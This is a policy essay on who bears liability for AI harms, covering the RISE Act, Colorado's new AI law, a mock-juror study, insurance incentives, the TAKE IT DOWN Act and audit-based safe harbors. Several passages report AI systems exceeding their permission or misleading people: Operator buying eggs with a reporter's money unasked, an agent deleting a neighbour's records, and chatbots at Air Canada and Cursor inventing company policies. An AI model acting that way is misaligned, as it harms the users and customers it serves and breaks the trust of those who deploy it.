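A law can instead leave most of the burden with the hospital, bank or employer that uses an AI system. Courts sometimes do this already. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

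In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would also protect the developer. Nobody could sue a developer over its product's errors if a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, had used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to warn professionals about known failures and publish technical descriptions of the system, including any hidden instructions it gives the model. The protection would not cover recklessness. A developer could also lose it if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new failure and the delay caused the harm.

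The bill would override state liability rules but give professionals no new duties. They would remain liable under existing malpractice law, and *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, stresses that they must still verify the system's output. The bill would not protect apps that advise patients directly or, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) notes, self-driving cars. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill in committee in June 2026.

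Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides the burden between deployers and developers. From January 1, 2027, it covers AI systems that influence important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, keep records for three years and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review to anyone who asks. Developers must tell deployers about the system's known limits and how to monitor it. Hospitals are largely exempt, except when they hire staff.

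If someone sues for discrimination under existing Colorado law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer owes nothing if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. Only the attorney general can enforce the other duties in the state's new AI law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law replaces a 2024 act that would have required annual impact assessments and, as Krieg DeVault explains, reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

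Contracts often push the burden towards deployers too. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told customers to check its output and capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. Some developers take on their customers' losses instead, as Microsoft did for copyright claims. Colorado's law voids any clause that makes one company cover the liability for another's discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

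### What mock jurors did with the AI's share of the blame

American juries often decide how to divide fault. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree to act as jurors in an online experiment. Each judged two of four scenarios in which someone lost $100,000. One company had developed and run the AI system, and someone else, such as an editor or a restaurant owner, had used it. That user is the closest match to a deployer, although Nguyen and colleagues call the company the deployer.

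| Scenario | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools and shared the recordings; a scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and fasted on the advice of the friend who had used the AI | 10% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel; the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers, and the author lost a book deal | 40% |
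| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up his website; it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37% |

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, saw the amounts on a live calculator and gave a final answer.

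About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario, giving 97 answers that assigned it some fault. When the AI was removed, some of its share of the fault moved to the user or the victim in 71 of those answers (73%). It moved to the user but not the victim in 31, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17.

The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. If we instead assume that everyone's share should grow in proportion, the user or victim gained more than expected in only 27% of answers. Three participants who judged the manuscript scenario show the difference. All three first gave 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

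| Second answer: author / company / editor | What the author gets if the editor has no money and the company owes only its own share | What the author gets if the company must cover the editor's share too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If real juries behave this way, deployers and victims will pay for some of the harm that jurors initially blame on the AI. A larger share of the fault gives a deployer more reason to monitor, but only if the deployer can pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a rule that would let victims collect everything they are owed from any company or user whose carelessness contributed to the harm. The rule would not help when jurors shift the AI's fault to the victim alone. Colorado's law does not create a rule of this kind, but it leaves existing ones in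 place.

The third phase tested the objection that sympathetic jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay. It used four rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the compensation. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold in their rule, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants whose rules had no threshold. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they moved final answers about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for making it pay the user's share, after assuming a promise about data safety that was not in the scenario.

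Participants read short descriptions alone, without lawyers' arguments or jury deliberation. In the kidnapping and weight-loss scenarios, the company had also done nothing to cause the harm, so participants may have been right to shift fault away from it. They generally assigned at least as much fault to someone who could and should have prevented the harm as to someone who could not. Juries may therefore blame a deployer more for not having a monitor once good monitors are cheap.

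### What each side can see

A hospital can compare an AI system's advice with the patient's records and find out whether the patient recovered. The developer may see the question and the answer but seldom learns what happened next. However, it knows when it changed the model and can compare results across thousands of customers.

Suppose an employer's AI tool accepts 30 of 100 younger applicants and 24 of 100 older ones. That gap could easily be chance. If 100 employers get the same result from the tool, it has accepted 3,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 2,400 of 10,000 older ones, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Only someone with all the employers' data can see the combined gap, and the developer may not know the applicants' ages.

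Colorado requires developers to send information to deployers but doesn't require deployers to send information to developers. The 2024 act's impact assessments would have made deployers look for such patterns, at least in their own data, but the new law drops the assessments.

### Reviewers, checkers and logs

Colorado employers and lenders will probably set up human review first, because the law names it. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* already advises them to develop procedures. There is a precedent in Britain, where banks used more staff to question suspicious payments after the refund rule for payment scams. Deployers would pay the reviewers' wages, and people who never asked for a review would not get one. The prediction is wrong if, two years later, Colorado employers spend no more on reviewers than similar employers in neighbouring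 states, or if they have mostly stopped using the tools.

Professionals would probably also buy software that checks AI output. Lawyers are the closest precedent, because they already answer for what they file. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal software companies now sell tools that look up each citation in a database of real cases. Lawyers have kept filing invented cases, so liability has not made all of them check. The tools can also fail to flag a real case that does not support the lawyer's argument.

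No database lists the correct diagnosis for each new patient, so to check an AI's diagnoses a hospital would have to pay for a classifier or a second AI model, which might make the same mistakes as the first. If the RISE Act passed and American hospitals' spending on such checks rose no faster than in countries where developers are liable, developers' immunity would not have created the demand for them.

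Deployers would probably also log each important decision, including the data the system received, its score, the model version and the reviewer's response. American banks set a precedent by using cameras to settle disputes over cash machine withdrawals. Storage would cost the deployer little. But nobody will see a pattern of discrimination in a log of separate decisions without analysing it, and a cautious company may avoid the analysis or have its lawyers commission it under legal privilege.

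Colorado requires deployers to keep only the records they need to show that they complied, which might amount to version numbers and copies of notices. Discrimination lawsuits will show what companies kept. If the inputs and scores are usually missing from the records of decisions made after 2027, the prediction about logs is wrong.

Most deployers will pay outside suppliers for monitoring rather than build it, as record labels hired firms to search for copies and British banks bought services that trace mule accounts. A supplier that monitors 100 employers could also find the age gap that no employer can see alone. Such monitoring would miss harm that appears outside the software, such as a patient getting worse at home. If developers include monitoring with their models and outside suppliers' sales stay flat, deployers will have got their tools from developers instead.

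### When insurers ask for monitoring

Colorado's law lets companies insure against the liability they can no longer pass on by contract. Insurance can weaken the incentive to monitor, because a fully insured deployer loses little when its system makes a mistake. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $40,000 a year in claims over a clinic's AI system, and an $8,000 monitor would halve those claims. If the premium is the same either way, the clinic won't buy the monitor. If the insurer takes $12,000 off the premium for clinics that have one, the clinic saves $4,000 and the insurer saves $8,000.

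Insurers have encouraged safety in this way before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts how they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and how its mark became a condition of insurance. Malpractice insurers later pooled their claims data with American anaesthetists to find safer practices, and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better drugs and equipment probably helped too.

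For AI agents, the blueprint recommends starting with repeated technical tests. Later, cloud companies and model developers would send insurers data on how each customer uses its agents. Several people who wrote the blueprint work for insurers or brokers, which would profit from a larger market, so its optimism deserves some caution. Its account of the industry's current practice is much less favorable.

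It estimates that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older kinds of policy that don't mention AI or charge for it. An insurer that hasn't priced a risk is unlikely to inspect it. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the gap suggests many underwriters haven't looked closely.

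Some insurers now exclude AI losses instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under an exclusion, the deployer bears the loss itself, so it has more reason to monitor, but no insurer tells it how.

The blueprint recommends excluding losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. Three developers supply more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The exclusion would leave deployers without cover for the faults they are least able to detect. But insurers cannot enforce it without logs that let them trace an error to its source, so they may start to require such logs.

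The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers are slow to impose strict requirements. While they were competing for customers, they had little power to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Ransomware attacks then surged, premiums rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and multi-factor authentication became a common minimum requirement for coverage.

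Even then, some insurers relied on what customers told them. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had said it used multi-factor authentication on systems that lacked it. Travelers discovered the problem only when it investigated the insurance claim. Insured businesses also recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach and bear the rest themselves.

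Insurers will therefore probably begin with exclusions and annual questionnaires, and require continuous monitoring only after expensive claims. Deployers would pay for the monitoring directly or through their premiums, and it would miss uninsured firms and harms that never lead to a claim. This prediction would be wrong if insurers made repeated testing standard before a wave of losses. They do have a reason to move faster this time. The blueprint estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold between annual questionnaires.

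### Small deployers and rubber stamps

A ten-person company that uses AI to rank job applicants probably has no statistician, and it may lack the data to test the tool. Colorado's law has no general exemption for small deployers, although a firm can argue that a full human review is not commercially reasonable. A small firm may also have too little money to pay a court judgment. Some deployers will use less AI. In a survey cited in the blueprint, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed the introduction of AI because they feared errors.

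Larger deployers can afford reviewers but may not give them time to think. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

Colorado's definition of meaningful review seems written to prevent such a routine. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's answer. But a log entry of just "reviewed" looks the same whether the review took one second or twenty minutes. A rejected applicant also cannot sue over an inadequate review. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney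 general can act.

Careful reviewers also defer to machines. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong, and the least experienced group's fell from 80% to 20%.

A deployer could measure this problem by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. Neither Colorado's law nor the RISE Act requires such a test, but an insurer could make it a condition of cover. The test would be more informative than counting how often reviewers overrule the system, since a low count could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers aren't really checking.

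## What would a safe harbor for AI companies produce?

Lawmakers can also protect AI companies from liability on certain conditions. One kind of safe harbor protects companies that respond to complaints, as US copyright law protects hosts that remove infringing files when notified, but victims still have to find the harm. Another kind protects companies that meet a standard or pass an audit, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the companies look for. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this exchange of immunity for audits and disclosure a "carrot".

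### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the closest American law to a complaint-based rule for AI harms. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim or a representative must sign the request, say where the image is, state that the victim did not consent, and give contact details.

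The Act imposes a duty, so it is not strictly a safe harbor, but it creates similar incentives. A platform that answers every removal request on time is not liable under the Act for images that nobody reports. It is also immune if it removes an image in good faith and the image later turns out to be lawful. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the removal duty, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

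A 2024 experiment suggests how much a legal duty to remove images can matter. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude pictures on X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as nudity posted without consent. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. X could have lost its copyright safe harbor by ignoring the copyright reports, while no federal law then required it to act on the others. If researchers repeated the test now and X still ignored the nudity reports, the Act would have failed at its most basic task, getting such images removed.

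Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The FTC tells platforms that victims don't have to report duplicates themselves. But the removal section doesn't define "known" or "identical", so a platform that reads "identical" literally could compare ordinary file hashes, which miss the altered copies that a tool like PhotoDNA would catch. The FTC suggests using hashes to stop removed images from returning, but doesn't say the Act requires this.

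Suppose someone posts ten copies of a fake nude of a teacher on one platform, five of them cropped. If she reports an uncropped copy, the platform should remove all five uncropped copies, but whether it finds the cropped ones depends on its matching tool. If the poster then generates 30 new pictures, she has to find and report each one. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls this burdensome, but accepts that reporting may be the only way for a platform to be sure that an image isn't lawful pornography made with consent.

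### The first months of enforcement

Most large platforms had a reporting form by the deadline. The publication Indicator checked 16 platforms three times in the week before it and found some way to report AI-made nudes on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to accept reports only from people with an account. A student's review found that advertisements for paid removal services could push the official forms lower in search results.

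The FTC's enforcement so far seems to have been mainly warnings. Its chairman wrote to about a dozen large companies before the deadline, and the FTC (2026) told platforms to be ready to show that they comply. It also opened a website for complaints. The FTC's September notice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asks victims to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit. Victims therefore have to find the image and then check whether the platform removed it in time.

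The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. It wrote that these companies appear to be breaking the law because they give victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. A nudify company could fix that violation by adding a removal request form and continue making the pictures, unless another law prohibited that.

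Prosecutors have seized some deepfake websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports on federal seizures in June. Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that a New York prosecutor took over sites showing the likenesses of 1,200 people. Seizing a website removes all its images at once, without a request from each victim. But both operations involved public sites showing famous people, which investigators can find far more easily than one picture of a teacher in a private chat.

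Nobody can yet say how many images platforms across the industry have removed under the Act, because it doesn't require them to publish figures. Techdirt urged them to add these figures to their regular transparency reports by the end of 2026, including how many requests they rejected and how many images they later restored. Without this data, outsiders also can't tell how often people misuse the process.

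The incentives suggest that platforms will remove too much. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a request is valid, and a 1% chance that the FTC would fine it for wrongly refusing. The expected penalty for refusing is about $5.31, more than most single images are worth to the platform. Unlike copyright law, the Act requires no appeal process and sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that she was particularly worried about false requests against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

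### Matching a picture or a face

Victims already had matching tools before the Act. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in 2021, lets an adult select an intimate image on her phone or computer. The device calculates a hash and sends only the hash to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies so they can look for matches. NCMEC's *Take It Down*, a separate service that shares the Act's name, covers images taken before the victim turned 18.

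People have used StopNCII to protect two million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. Many of those images may never have appeared online. SWGfL quotes Meta as saying it plans to share hashes of images it has removed from its own apps. If it does, a report to Instagram could protect the victim on other companies' services too.

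The Act did not lead to StopNCII's creation, but it may lead more platforms to join. Once a platform has to find copies within 48 hours, joining a shared matching system costs less than building its own. If few new platforms join by May 2028, the Act has probably done little to spread the tool. Growth in membership among services that allow user uploads but fall outside the Act would suggest another cause.

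Hash matching works only if the victim has the image, whereas face matching can find pictures she has never seen. In October 2025, YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program. A creator supplies an identity document and a short video of her face, and YouTube searches new uploads for her face. She reviews the matches, which can include genuine clips of her, and can request removal. At launch, the tool looked for faces but not voices.

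| Tool | What the victim supplies | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under the Act | The image's location | That image and identical copies on the same platform | Altered copies, new fakes and other platforms |
| StopNCII and NCMEC's service | A hash of an image she has | Copies on participating platforms | New fakes, images she doesn't have and other platforms |
| YouTube's likeness detection | An identity document and a video of her face | New YouTube videos that appear to show her | Other platforms and private messages |

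YouTube built this tool even though no federal law required it. Video creators earn money for the company, and a fake that uses a creator's face to sell a scam can hurt both the creator and YouTube. Business interest also helped sustain Content ID, and access to both tools is unequal. A teacher with no YouTube channel would have benefited from the same search but could not use it at launch.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill senators reintroduced in 2025 with YouTube's support, would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. A platform would keep its protection from liability if it removed a copy when notified and used digital fingerprints to remove matching uploads. The bill would cover harmless-looking fakes that the Take It Down Act leaves out, such as a singer's cloned voice in an advertisement.

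If the safe harbor became law, platforms would probably buy fingerprint matching to find copies of fakes that someone has reported. They would have less reason to offer face searches, which would turn up more fakes to deal with. People whose faces have commercial value would pay for outside searches, as record labels paid for copyright bots. Start-ups such as Loti already search the web for their clients' likenesses and request removals. This prediction would be wrong if platforms that don't need to keep creators happy started offering free face searches to the public.

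### Harms that never become complaints

A complaint-based safe harbor could cover other AI harms. Suppose a law protected any AI company that corrected a problem within 48 hours of a victim's report. The company would pay for a complaints form, case numbers and a matching tool to stop the same problem from recurring.

OpenAI has already used something like this for false statements. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery case that he had helped to expose. By late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off any answer that would have contained his name. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood, and it did nothing for people who had not complained.

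Haykel lists five incidents involving AI systems, and in each one somebody outside the company noticed what the system had done. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A mother overheard Amazon's Alexa suggest that her child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. A complaints system can handle harms like these because a person saw them happen and knew which product was responsible, but the list could not have included incidents that nobody noticed.

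Another of Haykel's cases shows how easily a victim can miss the AI's part in a problem. When the coding tool Cursor kept logging customers out, a support agent called Sam told them that company policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and Sam was a chatbot. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions because of the invented rule. They knew whom to complain to, but a customer who believed Sam would have complained about the policy, not the AI.

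A complaint-based safe harbor would miss more serious harms for similar reasons. Indicator notes that many fake nudes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that victims cannot see. Rejected job applicants and the victim of the furniture shop's agent may not know that an AI system was involved. Companies would have little reason to build classifiers for these harms, since each harm they discovered could only add to their work.

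The Take It Down Act offers a test of that claim. If the claim is right, the share of removed intimate images that platforms first learned of through victims' reports should stay level or rise. Checking this would require platforms to publish how they first learned of each image. The claim would be wrong if platforms that had never searched for unreported images began doing so soon after May 2026, and not because of advertisers or another law.

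### Protection for passing an audit

A safe harbor based on standards can address harms that victims never notice, if the standard covers them. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The 2025 version would give developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The approved organisations would set most of the detailed requirements, so the state would not have to write its own tests.

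Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Passing the audit does not give a developer immunity from lawsuits.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a federal duty of care for the most capable models. Stan reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court if the government blocked a release. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The senators had not published any text by mid-September and still disagreed over who should run the tests.

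| Measure | Status | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | Obtain a certificate from an approved private organisation | Some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage |
| Federal duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Design against catastrophic risks and possibly prove it to the government | No immunity reported, but the bill would override state AI laws |
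| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Pass an independent audit every year | No immunity |

The federal bill could still work like a safe harbor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's lawsuit over its design, because Congress had barred states from adding safety requirements for such devices. A developer whose model passes government review might be similarly protected if the final AI bill overrides state injury law as well as state AI laws. If the bill doesn't override injury law, a court could treat the review as evidence of reasonable care and still find the developer liable.

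The strength of the protection determines whether a developer goes beyond the standard. The developer in the earlier example could spend $2 million a year on a classifier that prevents $6 million of harm. Suppose the standard does not mention classifiers, and the developer would pay for all the harm it causes if there were no safe harbor.

| Protection for a certified developer | What the classifier saves it | Does it buy the classifier? |
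|---|---|---|
| None, as in Illinois | $6 million | Yes |
| Half of claims fail | $3 million | Yes |
| Three-quarters of claims fail | $1.5 million | No |
| Full immunity | Nothing | No |

If the standard did require the classifier, the developer would buy it under full immunity too, as long as the certificate was worth more than the cost of compliance. A safe harbor can therefore get a developer to build a tool that ordinary liability would not, especially if the developer could not pay for a disaster, as in the earlier billion-dollar example. But the people who write the standard have to know in advance which tool is needed.

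### What the standard would name

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill by Ball (2025), shows what a federal standard might contain. It would require the biggest-spending developers to publish a safety framework, but it grants no immunity. The framework would have to explain how the developer tests for risks such as help with biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, what results would make the developer stop training or release, and which changes to a model require new tests. It would also name the people responsible and cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Developers would have to keep unredacted copies for five years.

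If a legislature granted immunity to developers who completed a list like this, they would run the named tests, keep records to prove it, pay auditors, and buy software to collect evidence. Customers would bear part of the cost. The tests would miss harms the list left out, such as a chatbot's gradual effect on its users' judgment, which is not a catastrophe under Ball's definition. Each developer also writes its own framework under his bill, so immunity would reward companies for promising only what they already do.

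The prediction would be wrong if protected developers introduced tests beyond those required by any standard as often as they had before. Their published safety reports would show this, at least for tests they chose to disclose. The clearest evidence for the prediction would be that protected developers introduced fewer such tests, with no similar fall at unprotected ones.

In Illinois, developers would have to buy audits but would still have whatever incentive liability gives them to do more. The audits could also produce evidence for people who sue, so developers may try to keep audits narrow and reports short, as hacked companies do with forensic investigations. This worry is misplaced if Illinois audits regularly describe hazards that the law does not require them to cover.

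Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as what the law requires the auditor to check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half the plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. If developers could choose among competing overseers under SB 813, the overseers would be tempted to report favorably on the developers that chose them, as Gujarat's old auditors were with factories. The safety of an AI model is also much harder to measure than smoke.

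### Evidence from cybersecurity

Several states already give some legal protection to companies that meet security standards. Since 2018, Ohio businesses have had a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they kept a written security programme that reasonably followed a recognised framework. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, although Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Texas followed in 2025 with a law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, the smallest of which need little more than password rules and staff training.

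No one appears to have published an estimate of whether these laws increased security spending or reduced breaches. Companies often settle such lawsuits, so courts have had few chances to show how much the defence protects them. Texas may provide better evidence because its law applies only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and researchers could compare businesses just below that cutoff with those just above it. If the smaller ones adopt the named controls faster after 2025, the law probably caused the difference. If they also stop buying tools that the frameworks leave out, that would support the argument against safe harbors.

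Many states already exempt companies from telling customers about a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, which gives companies a reason to buy one particular tool. In 2011, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that publicised data losses did not fall at American hospitals that used encryption, and that cases involving internal fraud and lost equipment increased. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and staff may take less care with a laptop they think is protected. The hospitals that bought encryption may also have had more digital records to lose, so this is only modest evidence against a safe harbor that names a specific tool.

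A company can meet a security standard and still miss an attack. The retailer Target said assessors had certified it under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its systems. Target had also bought software that went beyond basic protection, but staff did not act in time on the alerts it raised. The certificate did not protect Target from lawsuits, so the case shows the limits of an audit more than the effects of immunity.

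### Can a standard keep up?

Supporters of safe harbors reply that lawmakers can require standards to change. Ohio gives businesses a year to follow a new version of their chosen framework. Under SB 813's 2025 text, the attorney general could withdraw approval from an overseer whose methods had become obsolete. After an incident at one developer, a private overseer could also require every developer it certifies to run a new test, which a lawsuit against a single company cannot do.

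The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took almost six years to update its widely used cybersecurity framework from version 1.1 (April 2018) to version 2.0 (February 2024). An AI standard that went that long without a major revision would be out of date for much of that time. The framework avoids some of this problem by describing general goals, such as detecting unusual activity, instead of naming products. But general goals make it harder for a company to know whether it qualifies for protection, and easier for an auditor to approve weak work.

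A safe harbor can also remove a reason to avoid looking for harm. Utah denies its defence to a company that knew about a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach from that threat. But a risk assessment does not count as knowledge of a threat, so a company can search for weaknesses without putting its defence at risk. Haykel argues that immunity should in principle encourage companies to be fully open about their practices, which would let overseers prevent harm.

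For AI, such a rule might protect a developer that looks for an unfamiliar danger, promptly reports what it finds and fixes it. A developer that found the danger and did nothing about it would lose the protection. Like keeping test results out of court, this protection alone wouldn't get the developer to pay for the search. An overseer could get it to pay by requiring some open-ended testing for the certificate, with outside testers choosing what to look for.

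Supporters of a safe harbor will have a good case if certified developers report hazards that no standard had named and overseers add tests for them within months. If most serious incidents at certified developers involve hazards missing from the standard, critics will have the better case, particularly if employees had suggested looking for those hazards and the company had refused to pay for the search.
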